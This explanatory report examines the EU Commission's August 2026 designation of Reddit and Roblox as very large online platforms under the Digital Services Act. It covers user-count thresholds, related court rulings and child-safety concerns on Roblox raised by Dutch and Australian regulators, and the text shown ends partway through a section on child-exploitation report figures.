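# Reddit and Roblox under the European Union's rules for very large online platforms

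## The announcement of 31 August 2026 and the law behind it

Reddit hosts discussion communities, each with its own topic. Roblox lets users build games and play those built by others. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, designated both as very large online platforms (VLOPs) under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA is an EU regulation that sets duties for online services carrying other people's content, with extra duties for the largest. In the same announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the equivalent category for services that search the web.

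A VLOP is an online platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as such. The DSA calls these users "average monthly active recipients", and each company publishes its user number, averaged over six months. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox because both had declared user numbers above the threshold. Designation puts a service under closer supervision but is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission accused neither company of anything when it announced the decisions.

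The Commission now has 28 services on its list. It began with 19 in April 2023, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The European Commission's supervision page includes YouTube, TikTok, X, Wikipedia, Google Maps, Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando. Roblox is the first game on the list, according to Kleffmann (2026), in *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, and the Commission classed it as a hybrid service because it searches the web as well as answering prompts.

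In its full press release, which has the same title as the notice, the European Commission described Reddit and Roblox in a sentence each and gave the same single reason for including both, that their users can spread third-party content to the public. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, took the inclusion of Roblox as a sign that the Commission is willing to apply the DSA to emerging kinds of service. That may overstate how much the Commission had to decide, because Roblox declared a user number above the threshold, and games that users build and publish for one another fit a definition that dates from 2022.

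The press release is the fullest official explanation so far. The decisions themselves presumably give more detail, but the European Commission's supervision page still listed both as "not yet available" in its update of 6 November 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published either since. The delay may mean little, since the page gives the same status for the decisions designating the marketplace Temu, from May 2024, and Pornhub, from December 2023.

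### Whom the DSA covers

The EU's older rules for online services dated from 2000. Two decades later, member states had begun to write their own laws on illegal content and disinformation, and a company could expect different rules in each country. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) cites these differences as the reason for uniform duties across the EU.

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information for their users. Online platforms are intermediary services that store content supplied by their users and, at the users' request, spread it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. A group counts as public if it admits newcomers automatically, but not if somebody decides whom to let in. The European Parliament and Council also excluded services for which user content is only a minor feature, giving the comments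 section of an online newspaper as an example.

The DSA can apply to a company headquartered anywhere, so long as it has a substantial connection to the EU. A company can have such a connection if it has a significant number of users relative to a country's population, but not merely because Europeans can open its website. Reddit, Roblox and OpenAI are all American, and *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, noted that the US government accuses the EU of unfairly targeting US firms. The Commission answers that its digital laws apply to companies wherever they come from, and it can point to the €550 million fine it imposed on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in July 2026. The DSA applies in the 27 member states but, according to PPC Land, does not yet extend to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

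The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law, or the law of a member state if that law complies with EU law. It has no list of forbidden posts of its own. Content can be illegal in itself, like an image of child sexual abuse, or because it relates to something illegal, like an offer of counterfeit goods. An eyewitness video is not illegal merely because it shows a crime.

A company is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user as long as it does not know about the content, or acts quickly to remove it or block access once it does. No one may impose on the company a general duty to monitor everything that users upload. Under these rules alone, a platform could host much harmful material without its owner being liable. The parts of the DSA that matter most for Reddit and Roblox are the duties of care, which cover how a company handles reports, explains its decisions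 and, for the largest services, examines the effects of its own design.

### The duties Reddit and Roblox already had

The DSA has two tiers, and Reddit and Roblox were in the lower one well before August 2026. The rules for the largest services began to apply in August 2023. The rules for all other platforms, except micro and small enterprises, followed in February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a guide for the general public.

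Under the lower tier's rules, a company must give users an easy way to report illegal content on the platform itself, and tell them what it decided and how they can appeal. If it removes a post, limits a post's reach or suspends an account, it must give the affected user its reasons. A user who disagrees can use the company's internal appeal system or go to an out-of-court settlement body, which the European Commission describes as faster and cheaper than a court.

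Companies must label advertisements and tell users who placed them and why they are seeing them. They may not target advertisements using sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. They also may not show minors advertisements based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. According to PPC Land, the ban on showing minors such advertisements applies only where the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, so its effect depends on how well a company knows its users' ages.

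The DSA also bans dark patterns, which are design tricks that lead people into choices they would not otherwise make. The European Commission gives the example of a huge "yes" button beside a "no" that the customer can barely find.

Article 28 of the DSA requires every online platform open to minors, except those run by the smallest firms, to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. This duty applies whether or not a platform has been designated as very large. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) opened an investigation into Roblox's measures for minors before the company was designated.

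Some of the coverage on 31 August did not clearly separate the two tiers. The Irish Times listed the removal of illegal content and the protection of minors' privacy and security among the additional obligations that designation would bring, and Schumacher wrote of stricter data protection rules. But handling illegal content and protecting minors are general duties, and the European Commission's press release stated that all three services were already subject to those. Users whose reports Reddit or Roblox has ignored therefore need not wait until January 2027 to complain. They can already go to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA in their own country.

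### What designation adds

Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, considers the special regime for the biggest services the most prominent part of the DSA. The European Commission justifies the regime by the significant risks that come with high user numbers. Nobody has to show that a service has harmed anyone before the stricter rules apply. A service above the threshold gets the same label however carefully it is run, so Wikipedia is in the same category as TikTok.

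The upper tier focuses on systemic risks, which are risks of the kinds listed in Article 34 of the DSA that arise from a very large service's design, functioning or use. A mitigation measure is a change that a company makes to a service's design, rules, moderation or algorithms to reduce such a risk.

Reddit and Roblox will have to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They will have to act to reduce the risks, publish reports on the assessments and the measures taken, and undergo an independent audit every year. They will also have to keep a public archive of advertisements, offer recommendations not based on profiling, and give data access to vetted researchers, whom a Digital Services Coordinator approves to study systemic risks. PPC Land, the European Parliament and a Council of the European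 Union document each give parts of this list.

The Commission also gains the power to investigate, in cooperation with the Dutch authority, how the two services work. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

As for which risks the companies should look at, the European Commission named six areas in its announcement:

- the spread of illegal content
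- ill effects on minors
- the bodily and mental well-being of users
- fundamental rights
- elections
- public security

The Commission named the six risk areas once, for all three services together. The announcement gives no separate account of the risks on Reddit or Roblox. The Commission did not say on 31 August whether any area matters more on one service than another, though a reader may well guess that harm to minors is the pressing matter on Roblox, which has many young users, and that elections are a bigger one on Reddit. The six areas come from the DSA's own catalogue and not from a study of the three services, which helps explain why the announcement does not distinguish between the services.

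The DSA, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that its service creates in the EU, including those from its algorithms. Reddit and Roblox will therefore each carry out the first risk assessment of their own service under the upper tier. Auditors, regulators or researchers will examine the risks afterwards.

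### The deadline and the companies' replies

The additional duties apply from four months after the European Commission notifies the company of its designation. The Commission's announcement gave the deadline as "by January 2027", while the Irish Times gave it as the end of December. Both dates fit the four-month rule, because four months from 31 August is 31 December, and a notification that reached a company a day or two later would move the date into January. The Commission did not announce the notification dates, so the exact day for each company remains uncertain.

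Early versions of the announcement contained errors. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) and Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gave the deadline as "the end of November", and the CADE Project's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* assigned Reddit to the Irish regulator. The corrected text gives the deadline as January 2027 and names the Dutch ACM as Reddit's regulator. The change of regulator is consistent with Munch's *Irish media commission de-designates Reddit as a video-sharing platform service* (2025), which describes how Reddit's provider had left Irish jurisdiction by May 2025.

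The four-month schedule is tight because Reddit and Roblox must each complete a first risk assessment by the date the additional duties begin to apply. On 6 December 2026 the four months have not ended, so neither company can yet be in breach of those duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, said the services would face "a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability" in keeping with their large impact on citizens and society. She added that the Commission would not hesitate to designate any other platform that meets the user threshold.

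Roblox told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that it took pride in reaching "this milestone" before any other games company in the EU. It called safety "foundational to everything we do" and said it looked forward to continuing its constructive engagement with the Commission. Reddit committed only to complying with the DSA. In the statements quoted there, neither company disputed its designation or named a change it would make to its service before the deadline.

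## How Reddit and Roblox qualified as very large platforms

The Commission could designate Reddit and Roblox only if each service was an online platform and had enough users. Reddit easily met both conditions. Roblox is the harder case because it is a game and its number of users is close to the threshold.

### Subreddits and user-made games

Reddit easily fits the definition of an online platform in Article 3 of the DSA. Users write posts in communities called subreddits, and Reddit stores the posts and shows them to anyone who opens the page. Some subreddits are private, and their moderators decide whom to let in. Posts there do not reach "the public" as the DSA uses the word, but the open subreddits are enough to make Reddit an online platform.

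Roblox users publish games rather than text or video, and Roblox stores these games and offers them to everyone else. The definition covers this too, because it refers to "information" without limiting its form. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Feedback for the European Commission on the draft Delegated Regulation* (2025), a submission from a working group on games, gives Roblox as its first example of a game that qualifies, since users can spread their creations to "a potentially unlimited number of other players". This wording is almost the same as the DSA's test for reaching the public.

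The DSA's exception for services where user content is only a minor feature does not cover Roblox, because people come there to play games that other users made. The exception might cover a football game that lets players design their own shirts.

Roblox might still object that it does much more than store what users send in, since it also sets and enforces rules for games. The EU's General Court considered a similar point in September 2025, when the fashion retailer Zalando challenged its own designation. *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, an overview by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, reports that the Court held that information still comes at least partly from users even if the company checks, modifies or supplements it. The Court also held that case law on liability under the EU's rules from 2000 cannot settle what counts as a hosting service, the DSA's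 term for a service that stores its users' information. This reasoning does not depend on what Zalando sells, so it probably defeats Roblox's objection too.

### The games industry's assumption

Much of the games industry had assumed that the DSA did not apply to it. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) traces this assumption to the theory that game companies provide interactive entertainment and are not in the business of carrying messages between users or publishing what users make. The theory has some merit, since the DSA does not mention video games, and a single-player game made entirely by its studio is not an online platform on any reading.

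"Game" is not a legal category in the DSA, so calling a product a game does not exempt its provider. Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at the NYU center, argues that the label should matter less than the kind and scale of the social functions a service provides. She advises other companies to examine their services feature by feature rather than rely on the name of their industry.

The center's working group had already put this case to the Commission. Five of its ten members came from civil society or academia, four from the games industry and one from a regulatory body. When the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published the submission, Roblox had just over 30 million monthly users in Europe, and the group predicted that it would likely pass 45 million. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that the designation is exactly what the group's argument anticipated, which is correct for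 Roblox.

The designation is a weaker guide to other games. The working group's next example, Fortnite, looks much like Roblox in that players can build virtual worlds called Islands and publish them for others to enter. The group also included World of Warcraft and Second Life, where players can open their virtual homes to other users, and even League of Legends, where players who join the leaderboards share their usernames and other account information with the wider community. A leaderboard looks more like the kind of minor feature that the DSA excludes. The European Commission classed Roblox as a platform because its users create, publish and play one another's games, and most multiplayer games do not work that way.

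### Does the DSA cover private chat?

The status of Roblox's text and voice chat is much less clear. A service is an online platform only if it disseminates information to the public, so messages from one person to another do not count, however many people use the messaging service.

The Commission drew this line when it designated WhatsApp on 26 January 2026. It relied on the 51.7 million users of Channels, according to PPC Land, and not on WhatsApp's private messages. Channels lets an account broadcast posts to any number of followers. The approach dates from the first designations in 2023. An EU official explained then that the Commission had considered one part of a service and excluded the messaging service, as Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations* reported.

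Companies count their users in the same way. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, accepts only that "some elements" of its services may qualify as an online platform. It counts only the users of those elements, and reported that their number was well below 45 million for the second half of 2025.

Roblox qualifies as a very large platform because of its games, and anyone who plays one counts as a user, even without typing anything. Its status therefore doesn't depend on the distinction between public and private communication, unlike WhatsApp's. It is still unclear which of the duties extend to chat.

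Some of the chat on Roblox is probably public, because a game open to any player who clicks on it arguably admits newcomers automatically, as a public group does. By the same test, a conversation between two friends is private. However, each running copy of a game holds a limited number of players, so a remark typed there reaches a small audience, even though anyone could have joined. It is unclear whether this counts as a "potentially unlimited" public.

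The definition also requires the service to store the information. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that game companies typically process chat as it happens and then keep it only temporarily or not at all, because of cost or privacy. A company could argue that live speech that it does not store is outside the definition. Roblox would have trouble making this argument because it says, in a passage quoted in the center's submission, that it collects and stores voice recordings to make its voice services safer.

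Private chat may also come under the duties because Article 34 extends the risk assessment to a service's "related systems" and to the way people use the service. The European Commission used similar words about its own new powers, which cover "the functionalities behind these services and, where applicable, any related system". If an adult meets a child in a public game and then moves the conversation to private messages, an assessment of the game alone would miss the most important part.

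The press release does not name any related system for Roblox. PPC Land, a trade publication, suggests that the phrase matters because Roblox's user-made games, creator economy and advertising are separate systems that share the same identity data. Its list does not include chat and is only the publication's interpretation, so it is weak evidence either way.

The Dutch regulator, the ACM, seems to read the Article 28 duty broadly enough to make contact between users relevant. When it opened its investigation into Roblox's protection of minors, it mentioned reports of people who seek to contact minors through the platform. But opening an investigation is not a ruling, and contact can begin in public chat as well as in private.

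The most plausible reading is that Roblox must consider private chat in its risk assessment, as part of how people use the platform, but that private messages do not themselves count as published content. The Commission's decisions might confirm or refute this. The Commission would have had to address the same distinction for WhatsApp, but according to its supervision page, that decision is not yet available either.

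### Who counts as a user

The size threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox moved into EU regulatory section*. Article 24(2) has required companies to publish their user numbers every six months since 17 February 2023.

Many platforms, including Discord, state only that they have fewer than 45 million users. The General Court noted this practice without criticising it. Mason Hayes & Curran conclude that companies probably need not publish an actual number, although some regulators had suggested otherwise.

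The word "active" is misleading. A person does not have to post anything, buy anything or have an account, because exposure to the platform's content is enough. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the General Court does not allow a company to leave out people who it knows saw the content merely because they:

- have not registered
- have not bought anything
- refused cookies
- used the mobile app instead of the website
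- were in a country where the company does not operate or deliver

On Reddit, someone who follows a search engine link and reads a thread without logging in can count as much as a daily contributor.

Companies may adjust their user numbers to count each person once and leave out unintended visits. Many count only people who stay for a minimum time, which ranges from 3 to 45 seconds depending on the company. Zalando chose 10 seconds. The EU has no common method, so each company has to choose a reliable one, and the result must not be too low. If a company cannot tell individual users apart, or separate people from bots, without processing more personal data, it must in effect overestimate.

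This rule decided Zalando's case. Zalando sells clothes itself and lets other sellers offer theirs through a partner programme. The Commission put Zalando's user number at more than 83 million, as Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* (2025) reports, while Zalando argued that only 30 million people were exposed to the other sellers' offers. The Court agreed with Zalando that it is an online platform only for the partner programme and not for its own sales. But Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the partners' goods, so the Commission was entitled to treat all visitors as exposed.

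Zalando's argument would be of little use to Reddit or Roblox. Users supply most of the content on both services, so few visitors are likely to see only the company's own material.

The published numbers are hard to compare because companies have no common method for counting users. The European Commission's supervision page lists 45.2 million logged-in users for LinkedIn and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out visits, several of which may come from the same person. For Zalando, it now lists 74.5 million users for the retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. Reddit and Roblox each have a single figure. The Commission publishes what the companies report and reserves the right to question their methods.

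Two other judgments of September 2025 may lead to a common method for counting users. Meta and TikTok had challenged the fees they pay the Commission for supervising them. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in those individual decisions, when the DSA required a general act. The Court left the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could write that act. It also held that the user number means the same thing for fees as for designation, but the Commission may use different data for each purpose, and the results can differ widely.

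### The numbers that Reddit and Roblox declared

Reddit declared 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million. The table compares these figures with those of two other platforms near the bottom of the European Commission's list, and with the figure Roblox had published earlier in the year. XNXX is a pornography site.

| Service | Declared user number | Amount above the threshold | Fall that would bring it to 45 million |
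|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 12.2 million | 21.3% |
| WhatsApp (Channels) | 51.7 million | 6.7 million | 13.0% |
| Roblox, February 2026 | 48 million | 3 million | 6.3% |
| Roblox, at designation | 46.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.4% |
| XNXX | 45 million | 0 | 0% |

PPC Land calls Roblox's margin over the user threshold the thinnest of any designated service except XNXX. This is true among services listed with a single user figure, but LinkedIn's count of logged-in users is even closer to the threshold.

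Reddit was not among the first services the Commission designated in April 2023, which suggests that it had not declared 45 million users by then. Its status now looks secure, because more than a fifth of its 57.2 million users would have to be bots or people counted twice for the true number to fall below 45 million.

Roblox, by contrast, is close enough to the threshold for the method of counting to matter. The company reported an average of 48 million users for the six months to 13 February 2026. It describes this as an estimate, warns of "inherent challenges" in measuring use of the platform, and says that numbers from different periods may not be comparable because its methods change. No one outside the company can tell from this how many users a longer or shorter minimum visit would remove or add. A change of method could plausibly move the total by a few percent, and Roblox is above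 the threshold by only about that much.

### Why Roblox's number fell

Between the two declarations, Roblox's number fell by 1.4 million, or 2.9%. Neither the company's disclosure nor the Commission's announcement explains the drop. The most likely explanation is the time of year.

Roblox had 152 million daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, 144 million in the fourth, 132 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 123 million in the second, according to Interspace Music's *Roblox Daily Active Users Fall to 123 Million in Q2 2026*. The chief executive, David Baszucki, attributed the decline mainly to seasonality. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox revenue rises 36% Y/Y* (2026) also reports the 123 million figure and the three consecutive quarterly declines. The last quarter was still 10% above the same quarter of 2025, which is consistent with a seasonal dip in a growing service.

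The dates fit fairly well. The 48 million figure covers roughly mid-August to mid-February, including part of the third quarter, which was the peak in 2025, and all of the fourth. If the 46.6 million figure covers the following six months, it includes all of the second quarter, when worldwide use was lowest, but also the first half of the third.

This is still only a likely explanation. Daily users worldwide and monthly users in the EU are different measures, and Roblox states that it calculates them in different ways. The EU number also fell much less steeply than the worldwide one. A change in method may have contributed. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT, Roblox to fall under strictest EU rules for platforms* (2026) mentions that Roblox had recently placed stronger controls on whom children can talk to and which games they can play. These controls may also have contributed by driving some players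 away, but that is a guess.

### From disclosure to designation

After Roblox declared 48 million users, the Commission took about half a year to adopt a decision.

Newman (2026) reported in *Roblox may be designated by European Commission* on 2 March that a designation might come soon. According to Digital Watch's *EU considers placing Roblox under strict Digital Services Act rules*, officials were still verifying the user data and had no deadline for a decision. At the end of July, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission would designate Roblox and ChatGPT as soon as August. The Straits Times carried the story.

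The Commission was more guarded in public. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that both companies had announced numbers above the threshold and called designation "definitely possible", according to 80 Level's *Roblox Has So Many Players It Might Become Very Large Online Platform*. Roblox did not dispute that it might be designated, and said in a statement that WN Hub (2026) reproduced on 4 August that the figures illustrated its "expanding user base within the EU". Roblox's declared number had fallen by the time the decision came on 31 August.

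Bloomberg's source and Regnier both mentioned Roblox and ChatGPT but not Reddit, possibly because Reddit passed 45 million only in the next round of six-monthly user numbers, which companies had to publish by the middle of August. If so, the Commission designated Reddit within about two weeks, far faster than it designated Roblox. Alternatively, the Commission may have been checking Reddit's number for months without anyone reporting it.

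Because of the delay, Roblox will have had more than ten months between the end of the period in which it averaged 48 million users and the start of the additional duties.

### How a platform loses the status

Roblox would fall to 45 million users if it lost about another 3.4%, not much more than the 2.9% it has just lost. It would still qualify at exactly 45 million, as XNXX does. Under Article 33(5) of the DSA, the Commission terminates a designation only after the user number has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

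If the fall is seasonal, the year-long requirement makes an early exit unlikely. A user count that dips in the six months to August should recover in the six months to February, and each recovery above 45 million would restart the one-year period. To exit, Roblox would need a lasting loss of European users or a change in its counting method that the Commission accepted.

The Commission can end a designation, as it did for the adult webcam site Stripchat. It designated Stripchat on 20 December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, after determining that the site had fewer than 45 million users. The additional duties continued to apply for another four months, until late September 2025.

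A platform that shrinks and loses its designation can still face a case. The European Commission's supervision page shows that the Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat on the same day it ended the site's designation. In March 2026, six months after the additional duties had lapsed, it issued preliminary findings, which set out suspected breaches for the company to answer. The DSA's general duties also continue to apply to a platform after it loses the designation.

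Roblox's next user figure is due in February 2027. If that figure and the following one, in August 2027, were both below 45 million, the Commission could end the designation that August, provided it treated two six-month averages as a full year. If it then followed the same schedule as for Stripchat, the additional duties would apply until almost the end of 2027. Roblox would have to complete its first risk assessment in any case.

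### Size is enough

Zalando announced an appeal to the EU's Court of Justice on the day it lost in the General Court. It argued that its curated shop poses no systemic risks and that the ruling leaves companies uncertain about how to count users, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025).

The complaint about counting is fair. The minimum visit can be 3 seconds at one company and 45 at another, and a legal threshold means less if each company counts users in its own way. The complaint about risk is weaker, because the DSA does not make designation depend on the risks of the individual service. The Law Society Gazette reports that the General Court rejected Zalando's claims that the classification rules violate legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. Amazon's challenge to its own designation failed later the same year.

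Zalando's appeal has not changed its status so far, and the European Commission still listed it as a VLOP on 6 November 2026. If the Court of Justice rules for Zalando, the consequences for Reddit and Roblox will depend on the grounds. A stricter rule on counting users could affect Roblox, which is 1.6 million users above the threshold, but would probably make no difference to Reddit. A ruling that a company can avoid designation by showing that it poses little risk would be a much larger change, and both companies could then try to make that case.

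Under current law, a platform with too few users cannot be designated a VLOP, however strong the evidence of risk. When the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights set out serious concerns about children's safety on Roblox, the platform had just over 30 million users in Europe, so those concerns could not have made it a VLOP. The Commission did not need them to designate Roblox in August 2026.

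## Roblox and the risks to children

Roblox hosts millions of games and virtual worlds made by users. They range from racing games and obstacle courses to "social hangouts", where people mainly meet and talk, according to *Roblox*, a guide for parents by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Players move through these worlds as avatars, figures they can dress and decorate. They can send text messages and, in some places, talk by voice. They can also add up to 1,000 people to a list of "connections", much like friends on social media, so players who meet by chance in a game can stay in touch.

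Roblox is free to play, but many games sell virtual items and extra features for Robux, the platform's currency. Players buy Robux with real money or earn it by making games and selling items. Roblox has millions of games, too many for anyone to look through, so it uses a recommender system, software that chooses which games each user sees and in what order.

Roblox accepts children from the age of five. Golunova (2026), in *The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets launches an investigation into Roblox*, writes that most of Roblox's daily users worldwide are children. About 1.7 million children in Australia use Roblox, and eSafety ranks it as their second most popular game. Roblox's EU user figure does not show how many of those users are minors, though the company may know much more than it has published. Hawley and Durbin (2026), two US senators investigating the company, asked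 it for weekly playing time and revenue for users at each age from 5 to 17.

Roblox introduced restricted accounts for children and teenagers in June 2026 (Shepparton News, 2026). Each game has a maturity rating based on factors such as the level of violence or fear, and a user's age determines which games they can open under these ratings. The table gives the rules as eSafety describes them.

| Account | Ages | Games | Chat |
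|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Kids | 5 to 8 | "Minimal" or "mild", after safety checks | Off, but a parent can turn on chat inside games |
| Roblox Select | 9 to 15 | "Minimal", "mild" or "moderate", after safety checks | Starts at an age that depends on where the child lives |
| Roblox | 16 and over | All except "restricted" games, which are for adults | On |

### Contact, content and spending

Talking to strangers is a normal part of playing Roblox, so it is hard to notice when an adult approaches a child. An avatar doesn't reliably show a player's age, and a child who has just enjoyed a game with someone may see no reason to refuse a connection request. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said in *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming* that platforms popular with children become popular with adults who prey on them.

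In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Predators often make contact in a game's chat and then move the child to a private messaging service, where the abuse is harder to detect, according to eSafety, as reported in Particle News' *Australia orders Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam to detail child safety measures*. Roblox (2026) told the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that it forbids users to lead others off the platform and filters text to stop them. If a predator gets past the filter, Roblox may have only the first few messages between the predator and the child.

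Violent and sexual games are a risk because any user can publish one, and Roblox then has to rate it correctly before a child opens it. Even a correct rating covers only what the creator built, and players in a social hangout can say or act out things the creator never planned.

The third risk is to children's money. Some games encourage players to spend Robux to progress faster or unlock content, according to eSafety. A child who sees a price in Robux has to convert it to know what the item costs in euros. Creators can earn Robux from what they sell, which gives them a reason to push sales. Some may use dark patterns, the design tricks that the DSA bans. For example, a game could show a countdown beside an offer that will still be available after the countdown ends.

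### The Dutch investigation

When the ACM opened its investigation on 30 January 2026, it cited public concern about violent or explicit content, people who seek contact with minors through the platform, and misleading techniques that push users to buy. It had also received reports about these issues. It had requested information from Roblox in a preliminary inquiry over the preceding months, and considered that information sufficient reason to open a formal case.

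The ACM expected the investigation to take about 12 months, which would mean a result around the end of January 2027. It said the investigation would take this long partly because the possible harm is not only financial. It also said it may conclude that Roblox complies with the rules.

The case covers minors throughout the EU, and the ACM has to judge whether Roblox's measures suit the risks, as Article 28 requires. Neither a crime against a child on Roblox nor a lack of known crimes would by itself show whether Roblox has met that duty, so evidence of how well the measures work matters more than a count of crimes.

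Roblox replied that it was "strongly committed to complying with the EU Digital Services Act", according to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Regulator to Probe Roblox Over Risks to Minors* (2026). It pointed to its November 2025 announcement that it would require facial age checks to limit communication between users.

Golunova writes that the Dutch Ministry of the Interior began a children's rights assessment of Roblox in October 2025, after the children's news programme NOS Jeugdjournaal asked about harmful, violent and sexual games. Golunova also lists Spain and France among the countries where Roblox faces legal scrutiny. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, welcomed the Dutch ACM's investigation into Roblox, according to PRII's *Coimisiún na Meán Highlights New ACM Investigation into Roblox* (2026).

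EU authorities have raised concerns about harmful games, misleading sales and adults contacting children on Roblox. Two other complaints come from Australia and the United States: that strangers can see children's profiles, and that Roblox's reports of suspected crimes are poor.

The European Commission designated Roblox solely because of its number of users. It cited none of these concerns, and its announcement does not mention the Dutch investigation. Platforms with young users are getting more attention, and Slaughter and May take the designation as a sign of this.

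### What the Commission recommends for minors

In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how platforms can meet the Article 28 duty. Golunova writes that they still serve as a reference point for judging whether a platform complies, and that national authorities can use them in enforcement.

The guidelines cover age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The Commission advises platforms not to rely on users declaring their own age. It recommends verifying age, for instance with an identity document, for adult content such as pornography and gambling. It accepts age estimates in some lower-risk cases.

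The Commission recommends that minors' accounts be private by default, so that people a child is not connected with cannot see the child's personal information or posts. Children should also be able to block or mute any user, and nobody should be able to add them to a group without their consent. The Commission also tells platforms not to exploit children's inexperience with commerce. Its examples of practices that can lead to unwanted spending include certain virtual currencies and loot boxes, which are packages that players buy without knowing what is inside.

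Most of this clearly applies to Roblox. Robux is a virtual currency, and strangers can use the connections list to stay in contact with a child. The ACM does not comment on the case while it is under way, so outsiders do not know how much weight it gives to each recommendation.

### What the Australian regulator tested

The best evidence on Roblox's safeguards comes from Australia, because the regulator there, eSafety, tested them. eSafety had been in talks with Roblox about child safety for about two years when the company made nine commitments in September 2025. These included private accounts by default for users under 16 and tools to stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent, according to eSafety's *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*. Roblox also agreed to ban voice chat for Australians aged 13 to 15, having already banned it for younger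 children. By the end of the year, Roblox said it had kept all nine commitments, according to PC Gamer's *After its teen social media ban, Australia is swooping on Roblox*.

eSafety told the company in January 2026 that it would check. On 20 August it announced what its testers had found:

- Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent.
- Children and adults could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games, again without consent.
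- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including the account name, avatar and interests, and the child had no way to hide it.

These results give little indication of how often adults contact children, and eSafety's announcement does not give the number of test accounts or attempts. But a few attempts are enough to show that a setting lets strangers through. A connection request is only a first step, since the child still has to accept it. The visible profiles make that step easier, because an adult can look up a child's interests and friends before writing.

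eSafety did not give the dates of the tests either, beyond saying that they took place earlier in 2026. Some may have come before the restricted accounts of June. eSafety evidently did not think that those accounts had solved the problem, because in August it accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from Roblox. The company promised to prevent adults from contacting unknown children without parental consent, make children's accounts private by default and tell users what became of their complaints. It must also hire an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including its age estimates. eSafety had never required such an audit under Australia's Online Safety Act before. If Roblox breaks the undertaking, the regulator can ask the Federal Court for an order.

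Roblox's commitments of September 2025 included private accounts and limits on contact by adults. Moon (2026), in *Roblox vows to make changes*, describes the findings as coming after years of pledges. Roblox, however, believes that it complies with Australian law, and a spokesperson said it had "delivered on the commitments we made to eSafety over the last 12 months", according to Reuters' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). Perhaps the company and the regulator understand words like "private" differently, since a child's account could block messages from strangers and still show them a profile. But a parent who had heard in 2025 that the accounts were private would hardly have expected any user to be able to read a child's list of friends.

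Sinha (2026) reports in *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia* that the undertaking lasts three years. Roblox had only three months to make the changes, and that period ended around 20 November 2026. No audit results appear to be public yet.

The Australian findings are probably relevant to Europe, because Roblox introduced some of its Australian commitments worldwide, including facial age checks for chat. Other settings, such as the age at which chat starts, vary by country, so the ACM or the Commission would need to repeat the tests with European accounts to confirm the findings there. If a European child's profile is as visible as eSafety found in Australia, it does not meet the Commission's recommendation on private accounts.

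eSafety is also looking at the rest of the industry. In April 2026 it ordered Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and the games store Steam to explain how they protect children from grooming and young people from radicalisation, according to Reuters' *Australia asks Roblox, Minecraft to detail child safety measures* (2026). Some major technology companies were still not doing enough by October, the regulator warned in AAP's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). Grooming is thus a problem for online games in general, and Roblox is the one whose settings eSafety tested and reported on in detail.

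### What the 65,381 reports count

Hawley and Durbin wrote to Roblox's chief executive on 12 August 2026 that the company had reported 65,381 instances of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double the number for 2024. The figure comes from a table published by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives such reports. It is not a count of abused children.

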